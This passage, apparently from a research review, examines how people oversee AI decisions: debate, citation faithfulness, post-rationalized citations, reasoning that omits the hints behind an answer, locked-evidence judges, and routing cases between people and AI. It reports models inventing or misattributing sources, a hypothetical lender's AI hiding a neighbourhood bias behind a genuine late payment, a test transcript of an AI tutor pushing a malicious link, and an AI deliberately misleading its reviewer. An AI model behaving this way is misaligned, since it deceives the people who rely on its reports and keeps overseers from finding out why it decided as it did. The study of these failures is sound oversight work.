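Someone who accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones has an ability of about 1 and a threshold of 0. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 16% of false ones has the same ability but a threshold of about 0.5, because they need more evidence to say yes. If half of the themes are real, both are right on about two-thirds of the puzzles, but the second person rejects more real themes and accepts fewer false ones.

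Participants without an AI had a high threshold of 1.16. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significantly different from zero. People who knew more about the task had higher ability, but their thresholds were no more stable.

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias." Investigators who need less evidence will accuse more innocent people. But a lower threshold isn't always worse. Participants were very reluctant to say yes, and a threshold nearer to zero could have suited the task better. The evidence display's effect on the threshold differed from that of the plain recommendation by 0.10, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06. The two displays may therefore not differ in their effect on the threshold, which weakens the case for the evidence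 display.

### Ranking answers with an argument graph

Weight of evidence connects each fact directly to each answer, but real arguments have more steps. For example, a cough may suggest pneumonia, and pneumonia may call for antibiotics. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing such chains as a graph. Each point in the graph is an argument with an initial weight between 0 and 1, and arrows show which arguments support or attack others and how strongly. A formula then works through the graph, raising the strength of well-supported arguments and lowering that of attacked ones, and ranks the possible answers by final strength.

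In a simplified medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics both end at 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways ends at 0.31. These strengths are not probabilities, and they add up to more than 1. Their advantage is that the doctor can challenge them, for example by lowering the weight of a doubtful test result and seeing whether the ranking changes.

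Yin and colleagues list properties that a ranking should have. For instance, adding evidence for an answer should never lower its rank, and answers with identical evidence should tie. Several existing formulas satisfy both, but it is unclear whether they also meet the requirement that small changes in the evidence should not overturn the ranking. That requirement matters because someone must choose the initial weights, often without data. The paper sets out a research agenda, and experiments are still needed to show how people use such graphs. A reviewer in a hurry may treat the top answer as a recommendation, which Miller's original proposal was meant to avoid.

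### Two AI advocates and a human judge

In the form of *debate* that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, so that the person could judge questions too difficult to answer alone.

In the best-known test with human judges, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, people answered questions about stories they could not read, while two language models that had the full text argued for opposite answers. Software marked the quotations that appeared in the story. Judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor the debate. The test was favorable to debate because the judges could not read the story themselves. A claims handler can open the hospital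 letter, so an advocate who quotes from it adds less.

The choice of comparison also matters. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges of debates between people were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges who heard from a single adviser. But that adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would have been right 50% of the time. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that reviewers, by contrast, usually know the AI is mostly right, which makes them reluctant to disagree with it.

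To test that situation, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers, about subjects such as surgery and contract law. Everyone could chat with a version of GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time when it answered alone. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the AI. People who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the AI. The arguments may have helped a little, but participants still did no better than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. The debate was also minimal, since neither side could reply to the other.

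In the main experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers and researched them online. Half also received questions from the AI that were meant to help them check its claims. The questions gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. This suggests that a debate should not reveal which side the AI favors, because a judge who knows may look for reasons to agree.

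Arguing both sides has a drawback when one side is plainly right, because an advocate must still defend the weaker answer and a capable language model can make it sound plausible. The opposing outputs that Jain and colleagues tested did not measurably help reviewers. Si and colleagues found that explanations for and against a claim reduced over-reliance but did not significantly outperform the Wikipedia paragraphs.

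Checking the quotations doesn't remove this false balance. If the Alder Street road bridge did open in 1932, the advocate for "inaccurate" can still quote the archive's line about the footbridge, and the quotation will pass the check. Debate relies on the opponent to point out the mix-up. If the opponent misses it, the judge sees a verified quotation on each side and may treat a settled question as open. The judge also has to read two arguments and their rebuttals for every case, including the many that a single link to the right page would have settled.

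## Whether the cited evidence is the real basis of the conclusion

A reviewer can check every quotation, follow every step of the AI's argument, and still miss the real reason for its conclusion. Suppose a lender's AI has learned to refuse applicants from one neighborhood. It refuses someone's loan for that reason, but cites a late payment in their file. The late payment is real and a plausible reason to refuse. A reviewer who confirms the late payment won't learn that the AI would have refused the same person without it.

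Cited evidence can fail in four ways, and each needs a different check. The table applies them to the sentence "The Alder Street bridge opened in 1932," which an AI has judged inaccurate.

| Failure | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | The AI cites an archive page that doesn't exist, or quotes a date that isn't on the page. | Opening the page |
| Unsupported claim | The page and quotation are genuine, but they describe a footbridge. | Comparing the passage with the claim |
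| After-the-fact evidence | The quotation is about the right bridge, but the AI had already settled on "inaccurate" from memory and then looked for a line that agreed. | Changing the line and running the AI again |
| One-sided evidence | The AI relied on the archive but left out a 1932 newspaper report of the opening ceremony. | A separate search for opposing evidence |

Reviewers can catch invented evidence and unsupported claims by reading what the AI has cited, but they can't catch after-the-fact or one-sided evidence this way, because all the evidence they see is true and relevant. Even a source that passes all four checks may be unsuitable. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a medical source can support a claim and still be out of date or cover the wrong group of patients.

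### Invented sources

In 2023, a US court sanctioned a New York attorney for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Web search has reduced this problem but not ended it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten older models and research agents. They counted a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of addresses met this definition. The archive is incomplete, so some of these may have been real pages that disappeared.

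Software can remove most dead links. When Rao and colleagues let three models test their own links and replace the bad ones, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the other two. The software could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because websites blocked automated visits or required payment.

The best current models seldom invent sources, at least in a field with a fixed list of them. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked the sections they cited against the statute book. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, while the weakest model invented 53%. These counts don't measure whether a cited section says what the model claims it says. A genuine citation is also no sign that the model consulted the source, since these models cited thousands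 of real sections without looking any of them up.

### Genuine sources that do not support the claim

To measure support, researchers usually split an answer into separate statements and check each one against the cited sources. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that automates this process, and applies it to seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported.

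Later models also cite pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from the web. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. A reviewer who clicks a link and glances at the headline would usually be reassured, even though the page often doesn't support the claim.

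More searching made the reports less reliable. The researchers varied how many times two models could use their search tools.

| Maximum number of tool uses | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different sources when they have to combine many of them. Part of the failure may come from the scoring. If a paragraph had one link at the end, the scoring program applied it to all the preceding sentences without links, so a page that supported only the last sentence would be scored as not supporting the others. The models date from before the second half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

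Some errors enter when one part of a system summarizes the work of another. Many research agents divide the job between a searcher that collects material, a researcher that writes notes on it, and an orchestrator that assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what each part wrote with what it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages the searcher copied from web pages had lost important context. When the searcher summarized several pages together, 62.0% of its sentences contained a mistake, such as an unsupported fact or a missing citation. So did 70.8% of the sentences in the researcher's notes.

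Hirsch and colleagues then gave the orchestrator the original passages instead of the researcher's notes, and told it not to use uncited information. With these changes, the share of claims supported by their cited sources rose by about 5 percentage points, with no loss in report quality. The modest gain fits their finding that the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports.

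### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is *correct* if the source supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *faithful* only if the source also influenced the statement. Suppose a model receives a document saying that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It might take the answer from the document and cite it, or it might answer from memory, look for a document that agrees, and cite that. The answer and citation are the same in both cases, but only the first citation is faithful. Answering from memory and then attaching a source is called *post-rationalization*. Some systems do this by design, because they write the whole answer before searching for citations.

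Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model chooses citations by matching words. They copied a short phrase from the model's answer into a document it had not cited and asked the question again. The original source was still available, so the model had no good reason to change its citation. The model cited the altered document 57% of the time when it was one the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 12% of the time when it was a random document.

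A later experiment on a smaller model found the problem less often. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked the model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the cartoon instead. The model switched citations in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Extra training that rewarded three versions of the model for correct answers did not make their citations more faithful.

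Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often a model cites the same document without the added words. This comparison matters most for documents that the model already cites for another statement. The model cited these documents somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the added words and every time without them, so the added words did not raise the rate. Wallat and colleagues reported a rate of 55% for documents of this kind but made no such comparison, so their figure is hard to interpret.

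The planted phrases show that a few matching words can determine which source a model cites, but not where the answer came from. A model could take the answer from the Heath Ledger article and still cite the cartoon.

### Changing or removing a source

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a source by changing what the source says. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, such as a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared in the passages, then asked the question again. A model that gives the false date has used the passages, and one that repeats the original date has relied on memory.

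Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the researchers could classify came from memory. The share tended to rise with model size, perhaps because larger models remember more. For the four models that cited sources regularly, 89% to 100% of answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers taken from the passages.

How often a model answers from memory depends on how implausible the false date is. One model gave 4.6% of its answers from memory when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model might rely on a believable source but reject an absurd one, so repeating the original date doesn't prove that it ignored the original source. The largest model also pointed out the conflict in about a quarter of cases, which suggests that this test could be harder to run on more capable models.

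An insurer could try this on the canceled trip by shortening the period in clause 4.2 from 12 months to 3 in a test copy. The traveler's asthma treatment in October 2025 would then fall outside the period, so an AI that relies on the clause should stop refusing her claim. If it still refuses, the refusal has some other basis. If it stops, the clause influenced the verdict, but something the AI has not disclosed may have influenced it too. The lender's AI, for example, might count both the late payment and the neighborhood.

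Removing a source is simpler, but the insurer learns less from it. An AI that still refuses the claim without the hospital letter might have found the same diagnosis on the claim form, or might never have used the letter. Abbas and colleagues measured how much less likely an answer became when they removed a passage. This measure scored only 0.54 to 0.67 at separating answers based on memory from those based on the passages, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

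The best method tested compared the probability the model gave to the disputed word with and without the passages, and scored about 0.79. That is still too low for routine use when few answers come from memory. If 80 of 1,000 answers come from memory, a detector that flags 70% of them and 25% of the rest would flag 56 answers correctly and 230 wrongly. The method also has a more basic limit, because a model may have memorized a fact and still take it from the passage.

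Checking whether a source supports a claim doesn't show whether the model based the claim on that source, because a model that answers from memory and then looks for a matching source will usually cite one that agrees. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, an automatic support checker did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. This was partly because the checker was weak, since the passages had been altered and contradicted those answers, which a careful reader would have noticed. In everyday use, the source and the remembered answer would normally match, so even a careful reader would see nothing wrong.

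### When an unfaithful citation matters

For a single factual question, an unfaithful citation may be harmless. If the archive gives the road bridge's opening date as 1934, the sentence is wrong regardless of how the AI reached its verdict. This follows from Fok and Weld's theory of verification.

Faithfulness matters more when the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. One late payment doesn't settle whether someone will repay a loan. A reviewer may assume that the AI weighed the payment against everything else in the file and found it serious. If the AI had already decided to refuse, its verdict is no evidence of how serious the payment is. Faithfulness also matters to anyone who has to predict what the AI will do next. If the AI is really refusing people because of their neighborhood, a lender who believes that late payments cause the refusals will look for the problem in the wrong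 place, and the refusals will continue.

### Reasoning that leaves out what influenced it

An AI's written reasoning can present an argument for an answer without mentioning what prompted it, so a reviewer who reads the reasoning may not learn the real basis of the conclusion. This happens even with *reasoning models*, which write out much longer working before they answer than earlier models did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the answers, and selected the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

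A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so the omission rate may be lower on problems that it can solve only by working through many steps. But omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not completely faithful. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

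Researchers can test written reasoning much as they test a source. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake, or reworded it. If the answer stays the same despite a serious inserted mistake, the model probably didn't depend on that step. But the model may instead have corrected for the mistake, so the researcher has to read what it wrote next.

### Evidence that the search left out

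An AI can use its sources faithfully and still mislead a reviewer by showing only those on one side. Suppose a file contains ten relevant records, of which eight support refusal when refusal is the right decision and three support it when refusal is wrong. If the AI showed three records at random, all three would support refusal 47% of the time when refusal was right and less than 1% of the time when it was wrong, so three supporting records would be strong evidence. But if the AI picks records that agree with its conclusion, it can always find three, and the reviewer learns almost nothing from them.

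This *selection bias* doesn't require any intent to mislead. Search software ranks passages by how well they match the query, so a query for "pre-existing illness exclusion" will rank clauses that exclude illnesses above those that limit the exclusion. Access can also skew the selection. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, an AI wrote a review of research on exercise and the nervous system, and 52 of its 62 citations were to open-access sources. The studies behind paywalls might have supported the same conclusions, but a reader could not tell from the citation list.

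The usual remedy is an independent search for opposing evidence. A separate process receives the statement, without the verdict or the original search terms, and looks for evidence against it. For the canceled trip, the statement is that the asthma and the pneumonia are the same illness. The process might look up how the policy defines "illness" and find the rule on page 3 that a doctor must confirm the connection.

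Researchers have not established how much searching for contrary evidence helps reviewers. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking assistant looked for evidence on both sides, but they did not compare it with an assistant that looked only for support. An organization could test the search by adding contrary documents to old files and counting how many the AI finds. Even a search with a good record can miss something, and "none found" means little if the AI looked for supporting and contrary evidence in the same incomplete collection of documents.

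### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

A designer can make an AI less likely to choose its evidence after reaching a verdict by having it record the evidence first, preventing it from changing the record, and then asking for a verdict based only on the record. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) on AI judges, which are language models that compare the work of other systems. Five small models compared two summaries of the same document. In most tests, the summaries had the same content in different words, so a judge had no good reason to prefer either. The researchers labeled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, and sometimes swapped the labels.

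The judges worked in three ways. Some gave a verdict and then a brief explanation. Others considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. With *locked evidence*, a judge wrote notes with supporting quotations on these four criteria, then scored the summaries using only those notes and added up the scores.

| | Verdict first | Criteria first | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
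| Called equivalent summaries a tie, with no labels | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict when the researchers corrected false labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift in verdicts toward a summary padded with redundant text | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |

Locking the evidence made the judges much harder to sway, but just asking them to reason first did not. Padding influenced the judges who considered criteria first more than those who gave an immediate verdict, possibly because the criteria gave them more ways to justify a preference, such as praising the longer summary as more complete.

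Part of the benefit may come from the ties, because a judge that calls two summaries equal is less likely to change its verdict when the labels change. A judge that always declared a tie would never change its verdict, but it would be useless. Tapwal and colleagues mostly used summaries of equal quality, so their results reveal little about whether locked evidence helps a judge choose correctly when one summary is better. They also ran each test once and did not report margins of error.

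Locking also can't guarantee that the evidence came before the decision. The judges' instructions included the labels from the start, so the labels could have influenced which quotations the judges picked. An insurance AI could likewise lean toward refusal as soon as it reads the claim and fill its locked record with passages that favor refusing. A stricter design would have one model collect the evidence without being told what decision it is for, but that model may then collect the wrong evidence.

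### A second model that sees only the evidence

A designer can also give the evidence to another model that has not seen the verdict and ask what the evidence supports. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how AI search tools choose their citations, uses such a blinded checker. The checker is instructed to judge only the supplied passages, without browsing or outside knowledge, and cannot see their titles, web addresses or publishers. It can answer that the passages support a statement, partly support it, don't support it, contradict it, or leave it unclear. For the claim that the traveler's two illnesses are the same, a good checker would answer "does not support," because the hospital letter lists both illnesses without connecting them.

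*VeriCite* (2025) has a system draft an answer, check whether each passage is useful, and rewrite the answer from the drafted statements and their sources. This can remove unsupported claims, but because the draft comes before the check, a final answer with no unsupported claims doesn't show that the sources led to it.

Checkers also make mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time on whether a source supported a statement. Suppose a checker is right 88% of the time on both supported and unsupported statements, and 30 of 100 statements are unsupported. It would flag about 26 of the 30 unsupported statements and miss 4, and would wrongly flag about 8 of the 70 supported ones. Hirsch and colleagues' checker matched human judgments on 76% of 50 sentences, but its task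 was harder because it also had to identify the type of error.

If the second model reaches the same verdict, this suggests that the evidence was enough for a model to reach it without seeing the original answer, but doesn't show that the first model relied on that evidence. The second model may also have answered from memory despite its instructions, or the two models may share an error, such as treating asthma and pneumonia as one illness. The insurer can test for reliance on memory by altering the clause and checking whether the second model's verdict changes. To find shared errors, it needs cases whose right answers people have established independently.

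A reviewer who sees the AI's evidence but not its conclusion does the same job as the second model. The reviewer decides from their own reading of the evidence, so it matters much less whether the AI's conclusion came from that evidence, from memory or from the applicant's neighborhood. But like the second model, the reviewer still depends on the AI's choice of evidence.

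## When the AI is usually more accurate than its reviewer

A reviewer who decides from the evidence alone avoids copying the AI's mistakes but also loses the benefit of its correct verdicts. If an insurer's AI is right on 95% of claims and its claims handler on 80%, the insurer would make fewer errors by always following the AI. This objection is more serious than the others because it applies even if an evidence-only display works as intended.

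Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether it might be better if the human is "asleep at the wheel." Collins discusses an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged the math ability of 44 job applicants. According to Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. But an employer could dismiss the recruiters and use the AI's ratings, so the recruiters' carelessness alone doesn't answer the objection.

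### When overriding the AI helps

Suppose an AI and a reviewer each judge the same 100 claims, and the only possible answers are "pay" and "refuse."

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 70 | 20 |
| AI wrong | 5 | 5 |

The AI is right on 90 of the 100 claims and the reviewer on 75. They disagree on 25 claims, and because each claim has only two possible answers, either the AI or the reviewer must be right. The AI is right on 20 of these and the reviewer on 5. If the reviewer always makes the final decision, accuracy falls from 90% to 75%.

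In general,

$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{AI's accuracy} + \text{share of errors corrected} - \text{share of right verdicts overturned}$$

Overriding the AI therefore raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the disagreements in which they override it. A reviewer who overrides six verdicts and is right about four of them raises the total to 92. One who is right about only two lowers it to 88. So a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful, but only by choosing well when to insist. (If a question has more than two answers, both can be wrong, and the reviewer needs only to be right more often than the AI in the cases they override.)

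Reviewers who see only the AI's evidence don't know when they disagree with its conclusion, so they can't choose when to insist on their own answer. If their answer is final, it overrides the AI's in every disagreement. On the difficult sentences in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the published rates imply that reviewers with the evidence were right in about 67% of disagreements, so it was better for their answer to be final. If the AI had been right on 87.7% of those sentences, as it was across the whole collection, and reviewers' accuracy had stayed the same both where the AI was right and where it was wrong, they would have been right in only about 30% of disagreements.

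### Pairs compared with the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the tasks were scored on different scales, the researchers compared them using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

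On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, with a gain of 0.46, but adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

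| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. But some of the contrast between the bird and hotel review results follows from arithmetic. When only one of the two, person or AI, is right, it is more often the one with the higher overall accuracy. People who override the AI indiscriminately will therefore raise accuracy on the birds, where they are better than the AI, and lower it on the hotel reviews, where they are worse.

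In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the average loss was measured mostly under that arrangement. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed the loss. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to establish whether that works better.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern also holds for language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Excluding outlying experiments reduced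 this loss to 0.20.

People and AI together did better in experiments that divided the work between them. The researchers treat this as something to investigate further, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, so some extraction errors may remain.

### Beyond fact-checking

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the success in fact-checking would carry over to other tasks. Rishub Jain directed this project too. The team collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including factual lookups, reading comprehension, graduate-level science, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with 420 online workers who had experience evaluating AI but were not experts in the subjects.

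The researchers set aside 300 questions on which the AI was almost always right. They used 40% of the rest to choose rules for combining the answers and tested the rules on the remaining 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of these, and a majority vote of the workers was right on 49.9%. The best combination was right on 69.3%, about four more questions than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

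The AI was wrong and the human vote right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have improved on the AI's accuracy by only about nine percentage points.

The researchers also tried to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident by showing them the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The AI alone answered 37.7% of the 122 such test questions correctly.

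| | All 122 questions | AI right (46) | AI wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown two AI answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI had got right. The gain of 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong was not statistically significant. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, which Xu and colleagues interpret as over-reliance. Yet people with the suggestions did no worse on the AI's errors than people without them, so there was no over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' test. It is more discouraging that the help raised people only to about the level the AI had reached alone.

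In another condition, the AI split each question into subtasks and asked people only about the ones it was unsure of. This raised accuracy on reading comprehension from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the final answers were wrong in all 17 deception cases. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a gardener to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this case into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

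People with more skill might do better. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, practice alone made unassisted fact-checkers more accurate. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 expert quiz players who worked with AI agents in 24 matches. The teams did better than either the experts or the AI alone.

### Tasks from AI safety

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were more evenly matched. The tasks, 3,957 items in total, included judging whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers collected answers from 416 people and used the most common answer among three people for each item.

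Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of items, and unassisted people were right on 62.5%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items, and only the AI was right on 15.5%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would therefore have given 78.0% accuracy. But when only one was right, it was the people 45% of the time, so always using their answer would have been less accurate than always using the AI's.

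Shi and colleagues then tested two forms of help. One gave people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. The other gave them subtasks prepared by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with most of the answers already filled in.

| Form of help | Human accuracy overall | Where that AI model was wrong | Where it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
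| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, down from about 500 to about 280 in Sonnet's case. Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the reply preferences.

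The help may not have caused the whole decline, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to conditions. The assisting models also had no web search, while the versions used as the benchmark could search on two of the eight question sets. On one of those sets, factual lookups, candidate answers cut human accuracy by 26.3 points, probably in part because the advice was poor.

### Routing and confident errors

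*Routing* avoids some of the losses by sending people only the cases where they are likely to improve on the AI. The usual rule, which Jain and colleagues followed, is to send people the cases where the AI's confidence score is below a threshold. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones.

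That policy showed people the AI's prediction, but this added almost nothing to the benefit of routing. An organization that routes its cases may therefore lose little by hiding the AI's verdict from its reviewers. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar similarly concluded that in radiology, unless doctors can learn to use AI predictions better, the best design gives each case to a doctor or to the AI, and rarely to a doctor assisted by the AI.

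Routing only the AI's unsure claims to reviewers leaves its confident errors uncorrected. Suppose an AI is confident about 800 of 1,000 claims and gets 97% of those right, but gets only 60% of the other 200 right. It makes 24 errors on the claims it is confident about and 80 on the rest. Even reviewers who never make a mistake can correct only the 80, because nobody checks the other 24.

The gap widens when confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Researchers measure this with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating GPT-5-mini's confidence, and all of them scored about 0.5 on the deception transcripts. The least confident fifth of such cases would contain about a fifth of the errors, so sending those cases to people would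 be no better than sending a random fifth. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong. A team most needs the AI's confidence to be informative when the experts and the AI disagree, but Gor and colleagues found that it was close to chance in those cases in the quiz matches.

Sonnet's confidence was more informative in the safety experiment, with an AUROC of 0.73, but still not enough to route cases reliably between people and the AI. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and form of help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer on all five attempts. A rule that compared how consistently people and the AI answered therefore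 chose the AI's answer, losing 39 corrections that people would have made.

An organization can partly close the gap by also reviewing a random sample of confident verdicts. If reviewers carefully check 300 verdicts and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. They should check the sample without seeing the confidence scores, since people put in less effort when an AI seems confident. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses experts' evaluations in a related way, to automate as much work as possible while limiting the error rate among the answers an organization releases. Both methods can measure how common confident errors are, but they don't identify the individual errors outside the sample.

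### What average accuracy leaves out

An insurer might reasonably prefer more errors if they are less harmful. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about radiology and bail, where a rare mistake can be extremely costly. If leaving an AI error in place does *k* times as much harm as overturning a right verdict, overriding helps when

$$\text{share of disagreements in which the reviewer is right} > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

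With *k* = 5, the reviewer needs to be right in only about 17% of disagreements. In the example of 100 claims, the reviewer is right in 20%, so always using the reviewer's answer would reduce total harm, even though accuracy would fall from 90% to 75%.

This argument assumes that people catch the grave errors, and some evidence suggests they can. On short, explicit robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 unsafe ones that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. With help from AI, people became less accurate at recognizing detailed unsafe plans. Their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. All of this evidence comes from written scenarios, so it doesn't show whether reviewers prevent actual accidents.

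A second AI could check the first more cheaply than a person could, but the two may make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. Always choosing the better answer from the two models would have been right 74.9% of the time. Always choosing the better answer from a person and either model would have been right 78% to 79% of the time, even though people were less accurate than the models. The errors of other models might overlap less.

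An AI that deliberately misled its reviewer would present a different problem, because the reviewer could not use its record on ordinary cases to judge the cases it chose to get wrong. This argument is untested, since experiments have examined only whether people notice deception in transcripts of other AI systems, with mixed results. In Xu and colleagues' study, people were right on 83.3% of transcripts in which an assistant might have had a hidden agenda, and GPT-5-mini was right on 81.7%. On transcripts of possible sabotage, people were right on 42.2% and GPT-5-mini on 57.8%. People were better at spotting social manipulation, such as an assistant fishing for a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at spotting suspicious links.

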